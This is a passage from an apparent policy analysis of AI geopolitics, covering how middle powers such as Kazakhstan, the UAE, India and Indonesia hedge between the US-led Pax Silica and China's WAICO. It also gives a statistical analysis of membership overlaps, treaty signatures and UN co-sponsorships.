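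If several governments recognised one another's licences without agreeing on test methods, a developer would apply wherever it was most likely to pass, and the least demanding laboratory would in effect set the standard for all of them. Smaller countries that cannot test frontier models themselves would have to choose whose results to trust. If the American and Chinese systems did not recognise each other, that choice could push them towards one bloc more strongly than any declaration has.

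A shared test would help governments recognize one another's results, but would not guarantee that they do. About thirty governments, including those of the United States, Germany, India and Malaysia, accept one another's security certificates for computer products, within limits. These certificates are based on the Common Criteria, an ISO/IEC standard. China's national standard follows the same text, but China is outside the arrangement and does its own testing. Governments also have to trust the people who run the tests, and a common standard cannot ensure that by itself.

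SC 42 is working on a series of standards for testing AI systems, a project on reporting AI incidents and, with ISO's certification specialists, a framework for assessing whether AI systems meet requirements. In 2025, it expected a specification for testing systems that keep learning after release to take more than five years. AI agents will probably be far more capable by then. Governments that want to test frontier models before an international standard is ready will have to write their own methods, and these could diverge even if no one intends to create a rival standard.

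## Kazakhstan and other middle powers that deal with both camps

Most countries that can't test a frontier model can't build one either, so they have to buy AI from abroad. Some middle powers (states with some weight in world politics or technology but no frontier developers of their own) buy it from both the United States and China. International relations scholars call this hedging.

### Hedging, neutrality and alignment

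Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who studied how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise, defined hedging in 2008 as pursuing several policies with offsetting effects when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. A hedging state gives up part of what it could gain by siding fully with one power, but it loses less if that power later fails it or turns against it.

A neutral state keeps its distance from both rivals, while a hedging state deals with both. An aligned state relies mainly on one power and adjusts its policies to suit that power. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in 2015 that trading with two rivals should not count as hedging, because nearly every country does it. They reserved the word for governments that leave it unclear whose side they would take on security. By that test, a country that buys Chinese phones and American software is not hedging. Joining both Pax Silica and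 WAICO comes closer to hedging, because each signature is a political signal that the other power may dislike.

Some governments openly work with many partners and call this multi-alignment. Kazakhstan has called its version "multi-vector" foreign policy for decades. In *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, Kukeyeva argues that the policy became more active after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. She examines Kazakhstan's relations with Russia, China, Europe, the United States, the Turkic states and the Gulf, and finds that it uses them to reduce its exposure to any one power and to gain economically and politically from its seats in international forums.

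### Two signatures in three weeks

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. On 16 July Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. By October no other state had joined both.

The State Department had reason to expect the second signature. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had publicly backed China's plan for an AI organisation in September 2025, as Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan* reported. The United States still admitted Kazakhstan to Pax Silica nine months later.

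Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and successive governments have promised to reduce that share. According to RUSI, the current government wants AI to make the state and the economy run better and to become an export industry. Tokayev has set up an AI ministry and a presidential council on AI, and an AI law came into force in January 2026.

The government gave similar reasons for joining the American coalition. *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026) says the country wants to process its minerals at home instead of exporting them raw, and to make components for batteries, chips and data centres. The government also hopes for investment and technology transfer.

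### Who supplies Kazakhstan's AI

| Layer | American suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, in both national supercomputers | None in either national supercomputer | None known |
| Data centres | Firebird, working with Nvidia | Companies with agreements on the Ekibastuz site | Kazakhtelecom; Presight of the UAE |
| Language models | Meta's open weights; OpenAI licences for teachers | 01.AI | Kazakh and Emirati developers |
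| Cloud | Google, planned | Extent unclear | Kazakhtelecom |
| Networks | Minor | Huawei and others | Russian companies |

The chips matter most. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The country had long relied on Russian computing systems, but Russia was short of AI chips itself, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Bid for AI Sovereignty* (2025). Kazakhstan waited for Nvidia's chips rather than use Huawei's, which an expert quoted in the article suggested as a "good enough" substitute, though not yet as good.

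Kazakhstan's planned data centres are much larger than anything it has now. Kazakhtelecom, the state-owned operator, has the country's biggest data centre network, with 25 megawatts of capacity and 47% of the market, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Supercomputer and Data Center to Boost National AI Infrastructure*. In June 2026, Kazakhtelecom and the AI ministry signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer, for a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Madiyev says it will run 100,000 Nvidia chips and cost $10 billion, or about $100,000 per chip with everything included. He plans to open 186 megawatts in 2027, more than seven times Kazakhtelecom's present capacity.

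Chinese companies are interested in the same site. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) reports that Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements during Tokayev's July visit to Shanghai, with a stated value of over $15 billion. Some involved Huawei and some involved the Ekibastuz valley, whose capacity could eventually reach a gigawatt. Parts of the $15 billion are only intentions. For example, the battery maker CATL said it was ready to build a factory but announced no location, cost or schedule, according to Orda.kz's *Data Center Hub and Humanoid Robots*.

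Kazakhstan is least dependent on a single supplier for language models. Developers built its two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on Meta's published weights. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that a third, AlemLLM, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. The same institute can work with both sides. ISSAI, the university institute that built KazLLM, sent a speaker to a Huawei forum in May to describe its and Huawei's complementary roles in building "a sovereign AI ecosystem" (ISSAI, 2026).

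China is strongest in networks. Chinese firms provide much of Central Asia's telecoms backbone and fibre-optic cable, as well as its smart-city and surveillance systems, according to *Reordering Central Asia* (2026), a study by FPRI, an American think tank. Kazakhtelecom has signed memoranda with Huawei and China Telecom (CAPS Unlock, 2026). The German Marshall Fund, another American think tank, says Western companies struggle to compete there because the market is small, complying with local rules is costly, rivals charge less, and there are language barriers.

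*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*, published by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, concludes that Chinese suppliers still dominate the region's digital infrastructure despite its balanced diplomacy. That is right about cables and base stations but wrong about Kazakhstan's most advanced chips, which are American.

Buying different layers from different powers also gives poor protection against being cut off. Suppose each power has a 10% chance of cutting Kazakhstan off within some period, independently of the other. If either power's technology could do the whole job, Kazakhstan would be left without AI only if both cut it off, a 1% chance. But if it needs both American chips and Chinese networks, losing either is enough, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Kazakhstan is protected in language models, where it has working alternatives from both sides,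 but much less so in chips, because a data centre designed around Nvidia can't simply switch to Huawei.

### What Kazakhstan offers in return

Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power. But it produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakh uranium made up 28% of deliveries to American civilian reactors that year, second only to Canada's. Data centres need steady power, so the United States has a growing reason to want reactor fuel.

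Kazakhstan's production of minerals used in chips is mostly still at the planning stage. Eurasian Resources Group plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year and sell it to Mitsubishi under a long-term contract, and an American-backed company plans to mine and refine tungsten. China has restricted exports of both metals.

Kazakhstan has bargained with minerals before. The Carnegie Endowment's *To Secure Kazakhstan’s Uranium, Chinese Players Were Compelled to Accommodate Local Partners* (2024) describes how Chinese companies had to adapt to Kazakh interests in uranium mining and nuclear fuel. Uranium gives the government some protection against pressure from either camp, since both want it and few other countries have as much.

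Kazakhstan finds diplomatic support easier to give, and it gives plenty to both powers. In November 2025 it joined the Abraham Accords, President Trump's project for closer ties between Israel and Muslim-majority countries, although it had recognised Israel since 1992. In Shanghai the following July, Tokayev opened his speech in Mandarin and called WAICO's founding "a decision of historic significance", according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), an account by Akorda, the presidential office. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its regional office for Central Asia. He also asked for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, which would help a country that buys from both sides.

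Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan offers China an institutional presence and offers the United States help in promoting norms. The American norms are the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety rules that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. Tokayev made a proposal about the model three days later. In November he and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting in Kazakhstan on AI and security, which gave him a forum that neither Washington nor Beijing ran.

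### American pressure and Kazakhstan's silence

On 14 August, Reuters revealed the State Department's draft letter against double membership. Late that month, Assistant Secretary of State Paul Kapur visited Astana and expressed concern that Kazakhstan had joined two "mutually exclusive" initiatives, according to a Cronos.Asia report cited by Radio Azattyq. The Times of Central Asia wrote on 10 September that there was no public evidence of a formal demand. Both accounts can be true, because an official can express concern without making a formal demand.

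Kazakhstan has given no known public answer, but its actions suggest it does not intend to leave WAICO. Four days after the Reuters story, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). In an interview with Xinhua around the end of August, Tokayev said AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and described his approach as close to China's. He didn't mention the letter and may not have been replying to it.

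American business kept growing too. Firebird signed an initial agreement on a data centre on 2 October, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Tokayev in Astana later that month. Alekeyev wrote on 9 November that the State Department had not sent its letter.

Most analysts quoted in the region expect Kazakhstan to resist American pressure. In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov told The Times of Central Asia that the pressure would probably fail and that the two governments would look for an agreement. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant in Washington, told Radio Azattyq that joining both frameworks was not a mistake, but that Astana had miscalculated by not expecting the United States to draw a red line.

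A compromise is possible because the two sides could treat minerals and chips separately. In January, before WAICO existed, the State Department's Jacob Helberg was asked about countries such as Kazakhstan that are close to China. He replied that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and distinguished minerals from semiconductor manufacturing. Kazakhstan mainly supplies minerals, the less sensitive of the two. Its published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitment to share data, computing power or controlled technology.

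Russia may be a bigger problem for Kazakhstan's data centres than WAICO. On 26 November Tokayev told President Vladimir Putin in Moscow that the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan's market, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Russia cannot legally buy advanced American chips, but they could be smuggled in from Kazakhstan, with which it shares a customs union and a 7,600-kilometre border. Russian firms could also try to rent computing time on chips that stay in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan has tightened its controls on sensitive goods and tracks them electronically. If it were caught letting Russia use its Nvidia chips, Washington would have a much stronger reason to refuse the next licence than a signature on the WAICO agreement.

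### The United Arab Emirates, which gave up Chinese hardware

The UAE had a similar argument earlier, with the chips at stake from the start. It wants to depend less on oil and has the money and energy to run very large data centres. Its main AI company, G42, is chaired by the president's brother and used to have close ties to Chinese suppliers. In 2023, after American officials raised concerns, G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund also sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance.

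Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, under security commitments that the US and UAE governments supported. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two countries announced a data-centre campus of up to five gigawatts. That November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that it met security and reporting requirements.

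The UAE kept other ties to China. It joined BRICS in January 2024, while G42 was removing Chinese equipment, and its mobile operators still use Huawei equipment. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from Alibaba. So American officials had limited the hardware near their chips but did not restrict the country's memberships or its choice of open-weight models.

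The UAE depends on American licences and on American forces for its defence, but it has still refused some American conditions. In 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly over American demands about Huawei. It would have to choose between the United States and China again if Washington demanded that it remove Huawei from its mobile networks, or banned Chinese open-weight models in any data centre with American chips. WAICO membership is less of an issue, since the UAE has not signed.

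### India, which leans towards the United States and keeps its other seats

India wants foreign investment, its own AI industry and recognition as a leader of developing countries. It relies heavily on American technology. Google announced a $15 billion AI and data-centre project in the state of Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India two months later. But Indian electronics factories depend on Chinese components, and Indian carmakers had trouble getting rare-earth magnets when China restricted exports in 2025.

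India's reasons for staying out of WAICO predate Pax Silica. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in a border clash in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G trials. India was unlikely to join a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai, whatever the United States said.

On AI, India is hedging more against the United States than against China. In August 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Within days, Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit in Tianjin, his first visit to China in seven years. Six months later India signed the Pax Silica Declaration while hosting an AI summit in New Delhi. Both the United States and China endorsed the summit's own declaration.

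India could belong to Pax Silica without leaving any other group, because the draft letter was aimed at AI initiatives that duplicate the American one. If the United States extended the condition to BRICS or to Russian weapons, India would probably refuse. Its market is too large for American companies to give up easily, which gives it protection that Kazakhstan can get only from its minerals.

### Indonesia and Uzbekistan, in WAICO with American suppliers

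Indonesia signed only the WAICO agreement, but it buys plenty of American technology. Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesian cloud and AI services, and the telecoms company Indosat sells access to Nvidia chips through a subsidiary. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 while applying to join the OECD, so it was seeking membership in both camps' organizations well before WAICO existed.

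Indonesia's main asset is nickel, a metal used in many batteries. It mines more than half of the world's supply. But Chinese companies control about three-quarters of the country's refining capacity, according to a 2025 estimate by C4ADS, an American research group. Indonesia wants the factories that come with refining, and China has built most of them.

In exchange for a lower tariff, Indonesia promised the United States in July 2025 that it would lift restrictions on critical mineral exports and cooperate on export controls. These commitments partly overlap with Pax Silica. The United States can therefore get part of what it wants from a WAICO member through a trade deal, without arguing about memberships. Indonesia would face a hard choice if such a deal required it to push Chinese owners out of its nickel industry.

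Uzbekistan has been the most open about dealing with both camps. It signed the WAICO agreement and is also trying to expand cooperation with the United States. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in August 2026 that American companies had the best chips and models while China had open-source models that were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both". Uzbekistan is not a member of Pax Silica, so the draft letter gives Washington little leverage over it, and chip licences would give more.

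### Egypt, outside both

Egypt is not known to have signed either text. It works with both powers, so it is not strictly neutral. The United States gives it about $1.3 billion in military aid in a typical year, and Huawei opened a public cloud region in Cairo in 2024. Egypt belongs to BRICS and has endorsed the OECD's AI principles. It wants affordable technology and foreign money, and it depends more on lenders than on chip suppliers because it has no data-centre project on the scale of the UAE's.

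Egypt has lost very little by staying out so far, because neither WAICO nor Pax Silica yet gives its members much that non-members can't buy. It could also bargain for good terms if it joins one later. If a lender or arms supplier set conditions about AI, or if either organisation began to reserve cheap computing power for members, Egypt would have to decide whether to join.

### Whether hedging holds the camps together

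One argument for hedging is that it prevents blocs from forming. A state with ties to both sides has a reason to oppose a split and can pass ideas between them, and a power that punishes the other side also hurts its own partners. The opposing argument is that hedging results from relaxed rivalry and has little effect on it. On this view, Kazakhstan can belong to both organisations because neither power has yet insisted that it choose.

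The first argument is right about costs. If the United States cut Kazakhstan off, an American developer could lose a $10 billion project and American reactors could lose an important fuel supplier. China is also not known to have penalised Kazakhstan for joining Pax Silica, presumably for similar reasons. There is much less evidence that hedgers bring the two powers closer. Tokayev has proposed common test standards, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted any because of Kazakhstan.

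The UAE's experience supports the second argument. G42 gave up Chinese hardware fairly quickly once access to American chips depended on it, just as Britain had reversed its decision on Huawei once the supply of chips was at stake. In both cases the weaker state wanted to keep its good relations with China but could not get the American technology anywhere else.

Pressure can also drive a country that deals with both camps to the other side. In the mid-1950s Egypt bought arms from the Soviet bloc while asking the United States and Britain to help finance the Aswan High Dam. The United States withdrew its offer in July 1956. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal a week later, and the Soviet Union eventually paid for much of the dam. A country that wants large data centres has less room to switch than Egypt had, because the Soviet Union could replace American money but China cannot yet export enough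 advanced chips to replace Nvidia.

The second argument is stronger, but what the great powers have tolerated depends on the subject. The United States objected to Chinese hardware near its chips but accepted the UAE's BRICS membership, and it has treated minerals as less sensitive than semiconductors. As long as it restricts only equipment, a country can keep both American data centres and Chinese phone networks by separating them within its borders. The draft letter would have restricted memberships, and a country hedging between the two camps could not get around that by separating equipment.

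### Pooling computing power and building a third group

Middle powers could also try to depend less on both camps. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case at Davos in January 2026, urging them to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Canada has so far kept its options open on AI. In September, Radio Azattyq listed it as an observer at Pax Silica, along with Estonia and Taiwan.

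Proposals for joint AI projects usually borrow from earlier European ones. Some would create a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European governments fund together, and others an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that several governments built up to compete with Boeing. A CERN for AI would mainly do research, while an Airbus for AI would sell products and so would also have to find customers. The European Union has gone furthest in practice, with a plan for several "AI gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each.

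The obvious difficulty is scale. By the UN scientific panel's figures, if every country other than the United States and China pooled its largest AI supercomputers, they would have two-thirds as much computing power as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. New spending would narrow the gap only slowly. By Madiyev's figures, ten governments paying $1 billion each could build one site like the valley planned at Ekibastuz. Amazon, by comparison, said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, much of it in AI.

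A shared data centre would probably run on American chips, so the United States could still refuse an export licence. Kazakhstan hired Presight, an Emirati company, to build its first national supercomputer, the kind of partnership between middle powers that these proposals recommend. The project still stalled until the American government allowed the chips to be exported.

Some middle powers control things the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used in AI chips, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment. If these countries together threatened to withhold supplies, they could bargain over access to frontier models or over safety rules. But all three have joined Pax Silica, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for protection from their neighbours. They would be taking a large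 risk for countries such as Egypt or Indonesia, which have much less to offer them than the United States does.

Smaller joint projects avoid most of these problems. A group of countries could adapt open-weight models to its own languages, or run a laboratory that tests other countries' models before its members buy them. Both would need far less computing power than a frontier developer uses. A testing laboratory would be especially useful to a government that buys from both sides, because the government could have American and Chinese models checked by the same method instead of relying on the suppliers' claims.

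## What signatures and co-sponsorships show about blocs

Kazakhstan attracted attention as the only government to join both Pax Silica and WAICO. RUSI counted 25 Pax Silica signatories in October 2026, when WAICO had 38 members. Such a small overlap suggests that governments have sorted themselves into two camps, although since 2023 they have also signed many other AI texts, often alongside rivals. Some of those texts required almost nothing of them.

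### What each act costs

To co-sponsor a General Assembly resolution, a government's diplomats add its name to a list before the Assembly acts. This costs no money and creates no obligation.

A summit declaration is a slightly stronger political commitment, because a leader or minister endorses it in public, but it is still not binding. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the *Pax Silica Declaration* "non-binding" two days after the launch. Much of the declaration states what the signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "believe".

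Signing a treaty is a more serious step than co-sponsorship, but it doesn't fully bind a state. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) described the signatories as founding members of WAICO from the day of the ceremony. In law, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The political consequences can be greater. In July, analysts warned that joining WAICO could limit Indonesia's access to American models and proprietary technology (Yuniar, *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, 2026).

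Ratification brings actual obligations, in WAICO's case annual contributions, and China was the first to accept them, as 曹 and 孙 reported in November.

Aligning with a bloc demands the most sacrifice when it means giving up technology. The Emirati company G42 phased out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips, but that decision does not appear on any list of signatories. Such lists are therefore most complete for acts that are weak evidence of a government's loyalties.

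### Nine declarations, civilian and military

| Text | Date | Backers | United States | China | Other notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Russia |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | India, Brazil |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | Brazil |
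| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Nearly 90 | Yes | Yes | Over 100 UN members |
| The Hague call to action (military) | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration (military) | 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | Russia, India |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action (military) | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Russia |
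| A Coruña document (military) | February 2026 | 35 | No | No | 50 of the 85 states attending |

The United States and China took different positions on five of these nine texts and the same position on four, including one that both refused. If governments had already formed two blocs, the two countries would usually be on opposite sides and their partners would follow them.

Their partners did not follow them closely either. Of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley, 14 later joined Pax Silica and four (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) joined WAICO. Indonesia and Kenya also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China did not, although it had sent a delegation. Germany, India, Japan and South Korea signed with China in Paris, while the United States refused.

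States can also refuse to sign the same text for different reasons, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris summit. Vice President J.D. Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on how global governance would work in practice and too weak on national security. A data set that records both countries only as "did not sign" would make them look aligned.

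A year later both signed in New Delhi, but American policy had not become friendlier to global rules. At the summit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios praised Vance's Paris speech for trying to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology. Kratsios preferred regulation of particular uses and sectors. The New Delhi text suited that position better because it was voluntary and dealt with subjects such as energy-efficient AI, so the American decision to sign reflects a change in the document more than in alignment.

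The United States and China have both moved away from common texts on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the subject in 2023, and both powers endorsed the first call to action in The Hague. China did not endorse the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, neither power signed. Only 35 of the 85 governments present did, including Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. This divided the two strongest military powers from a group made up largely of American allies, which is not the division one would expect from Pax Silica and WAICO.

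### One shared member instead of five

Pax Silica and WAICO are a better test, because joining either one means more than endorsing general principles. Pax Silica has 25 members and WAICO has 38. If each had recruited independently and at random from the 193 UN members, the expected number of shared members would be 25 × 38 / 193, or about 4.9.

The chance of drawing no marked names at all is

155/193 × 154/192 × … × 131/169 ≈ 0.3%.

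The chance of drawing exactly one shared member is about 2.0%, and the chance of drawing one or none is about 2.3%. These probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, the usual way to check whether two lists overlap less, or more, than chance would produce.

Counts of Pax Silica's signatories vary. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 in August, after Italy joined. ORF America counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, although Taiwan is usually listed as an observer.

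Estonia shows how such differences arise. It became an observer in Pax Silica in June and signed a declaration on AI the same day, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). A quick reader could easily mistakenly count it as a full member.

The table below uses the fullest set of names: 26 states that signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. It leaves out WAICO's unidentified 38th member and the European Union, which is not a UN member state.

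| UN regional group | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others (29) | 12: Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | 0 |
| Eastern European (23) | 0 | 4: Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and Caribbean (33) | 6: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | 5: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
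| Asia and the Pacific (54) | 8: India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 15: Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| African (54) | 0 | 13: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |

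With 26 Pax Silica states and 38 WAICO members, the expected overlap rises to 5.1 and the chance of one or fewer shared members falls to 1.8%. With only 24 Pax Silica states, that chance would be 2.8%, so disagreement about the exact count makes little difference.

How the European Union is counted matters much more. The European Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, but only seven of the 27 member states had also signed individually. If the other 20 were also counted, the expected overlap would be about nine, and the chance of an overlap of one or fewer would fall well below 0.1%. The camps would then look much further apart, even though no government had made a new decision.

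### Why states are not names in a hat

The calculation shows that the two memberships were not independent. It does not show that AI, or American pressure, separated them.

Geography explains a good deal of the low overlap. No African state has signed the Pax Silica Declaration and no state in the UN's Western group has joined WAICO, so those two groups could not have had any shared members. Repeating the calculation within each region, with the regional totals fixed, gives an expected overlap of 8 × 15 / 54, or 2.2, in Asia and the Pacific and 6 × 5 / 33, or 0.9, in Latin America and the Caribbean. The total is about 3.1 rather than five, and the chance of one or fewer shared members rises to about 12%. An overlap of one is therefore somewhat low but not remarkable.

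Region is partly a proxy for older ties. Thirteen of the Pax Silica signatories besides the United States are NATO members or American treaty allies in the Pacific. On the WAICO side, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia have been under American sanctions for years. Whatever happened in AI, it was unlikely that Japan would join WAICO or that Iran would be invited to Pax Silica.

WAICO is open to every state, but the United States chooses which states to invite into Pax Silica. The list of Pax Silica signatories therefore doesn't show whether an absent state such as Laos refused an invitation or never received one.

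The American draft letter against double membership came too late to have caused the separation, because every government in the table had signed by the end of July, two weeks before Reuters revealed the letter. Governments may already have guessed that Washington would object.

These conclusions about blocs also depend partly on one government's decision, which is a weakness. If one more Pax Silica state joined WAICO, the chance of an overlap that small would rise from 1.8% to 7.5% in the simple calculation for 26 and 38 members.

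### At least 70 states backed both UN resolutions

The two 2024 UN resolutions on AI shared many co-sponsors. The American-led resolution had 123 co-sponsors and the Chinese-led one had more than 140. Since the UN has only 193 members, at least 123 + 140 − 193 = 70 states must have co-sponsored both. China and the United States each backed the other's resolution.

If governments had chosen independently whether to co-sponsor each resolution, about 89 would have co-sponsored both, so the minimum overlap of 70 does not show that co-sponsors of one were especially keen on the other. The size of the two lists is more informative, because it means that at least 70 governments co-sponsored both when they could have shown loyalty to one side by staying off the other's list.

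But the states that supported both resolutions gave up nothing by doing so. The resolutions cover compatible subjects, safe AI and help with building AI skills, and neither sponsor asked for exclusive support. Pax Silica and WAICO offer more and might ask for more in return. The contrast between 70 shared supporters and one is partly due to this difference in what support requires of states. It also reflects the size of the lists and their timing, because the United States had a different administration in 2024.

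Governments can co-sponsor a resolution until the Assembly adopts it, by which time it is clear that it will pass. Some late co-sponsors join because they agree with the text, and others because they want to be seen with the winning side. The names on the first published draft are better evidence of who shaped and promoted the text, so a researcher looking for blocs should give them more weight, or at least count them separately.

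### Estimating positions from UN votes

Political scientists usually prefer votes to co-sponsorships because a government can vote no. The standard method, which Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published in 2017, gives each state a yearly position on a line, called its ideal point. The main dimension in their results roughly measures support for the American-led international order.

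The model gives every state an underlying level of support for each resolution:

support = *β* × *θ* + random error

Here *θ* is the state's ideal point, and *β* measures how strongly the resolution divides states along the line. Each resolution also has two thresholds. A state votes no if its support is below the lower one, abstains if it is between them, and votes yes if it is above the upper one.

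For example, suppose *β* is 1, the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, and the random error follows a standard normal distribution. A state with an ideal point of 1 votes yes 69% of the time, abstains 24% of the time and votes no 7% of the time. For a state at −1, the chances of yes and no are reversed. A computer estimates the ideal points and thresholds by finding the values that best account for thousands of actual votes.

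Earlier studies mostly measured how often two states voted the same way, which can mislead when the agenda changes. If the Assembly spends one year on nuclear weapons and the next on Israel, two governments may seem to move further apart although neither has changed its views. Bailey and his colleagues dealt with this by using resolutions that return almost unchanged from year to year. They hold the thresholds of such a resolution constant, so a different vote on it is treated as a change in the state's views rather than in the resolution.

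The method needs many contested votes, and there are hardly any on civilian AI. The Assembly adopted both 2024 resolutions by consensus, so the record doesn't show which states were enthusiastic and which were reluctant but stayed silent. The clearest case is the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States let the Assembly create the panel without a vote in 2025, but voted against the appointment of its members six months later. A researcher who had only the first decision would have recorded agreement.

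The later vote of 117 to two set the United States and Paraguay against a majority that included China, Germany, India and Japan. This is useful evidence against a disciplined American bloc, but one lopsided vote can't show how the 117 governments in the majority differ from one another. The absence of 72 states is also hard to interpret, since small missions often miss votes for lack of staff.

Military AI has produced more votes, and they do not closely follow the American–Chinese divide. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that Russia opposed. In November 2025 both countries voted against a similar resolution, which passed in the Assembly's disarmament committee by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions. They voted the same way because both have large armed forces and wanted to avoid new limits on weapons they may use, not because they had formed a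 bloc.

Ideal points would be more promising as a baseline. A researcher could estimate each state's position from votes on all subjects before 2025 and check how well it predicts membership of Pax Silica or WAICO. If the prediction is almost perfect, the AI groups mostly reproduce older alignments. If many states joined the group that their voting record made less likely, something specific to AI must have influenced them, such as a need for chips or cheap models. India would be an interesting case because it joined Pax Silica but often votes differently from the United States at the UN.

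Another method treats signatures as a network. The researcher links two states each time they sign the same text, giving more weight to texts that are burdensome or rarely signed. An algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups with more internal links than their members' overall activity would predict. This can identify blocs that nobody had named in advance, but the groups may instead reflect region or include the countries that host and attend many summits. To avoid this, the comparison has to account for region, income and which states received invitations.

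### What 714 policy documents can show

Turobov, Coyle and Harding, researchers at the University of Cambridge, looked at texts instead of signatures. For *Moving beyond competition*, they collected 714 policy documents on AI from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the United Nations. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed them by hand, and mapped the connections between them.

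Turobov and colleagues concluded that the four organisations' approaches complement one another rather than conflict. Each organisation began with its own concerns, such as development at the UN and security at NATO. Most of the documents from 2016 to 2018 were optimistic about the technology. Attention to ethics and risk grew from 2019, and from 2022 the organisations tried to balance innovation with governance. The researchers recommend cooperation on specific subjects, including farming, health, education, the environment and cybersecurity, instead of waiting for governments to agree on broad principles.

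The finding is reasonable for those four organisations but is weak evidence about rival blocs. The OECD and NATO, which consist mostly of the United States and its partners, supplied 508 of the documents, or 71%. China belongs to neither. The two organisations would be expected to agree even if two blocs had fully formed. The sample also contains nothing from BRICS or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and it ends before China's UN resolution, Pax Silica and WAICO.

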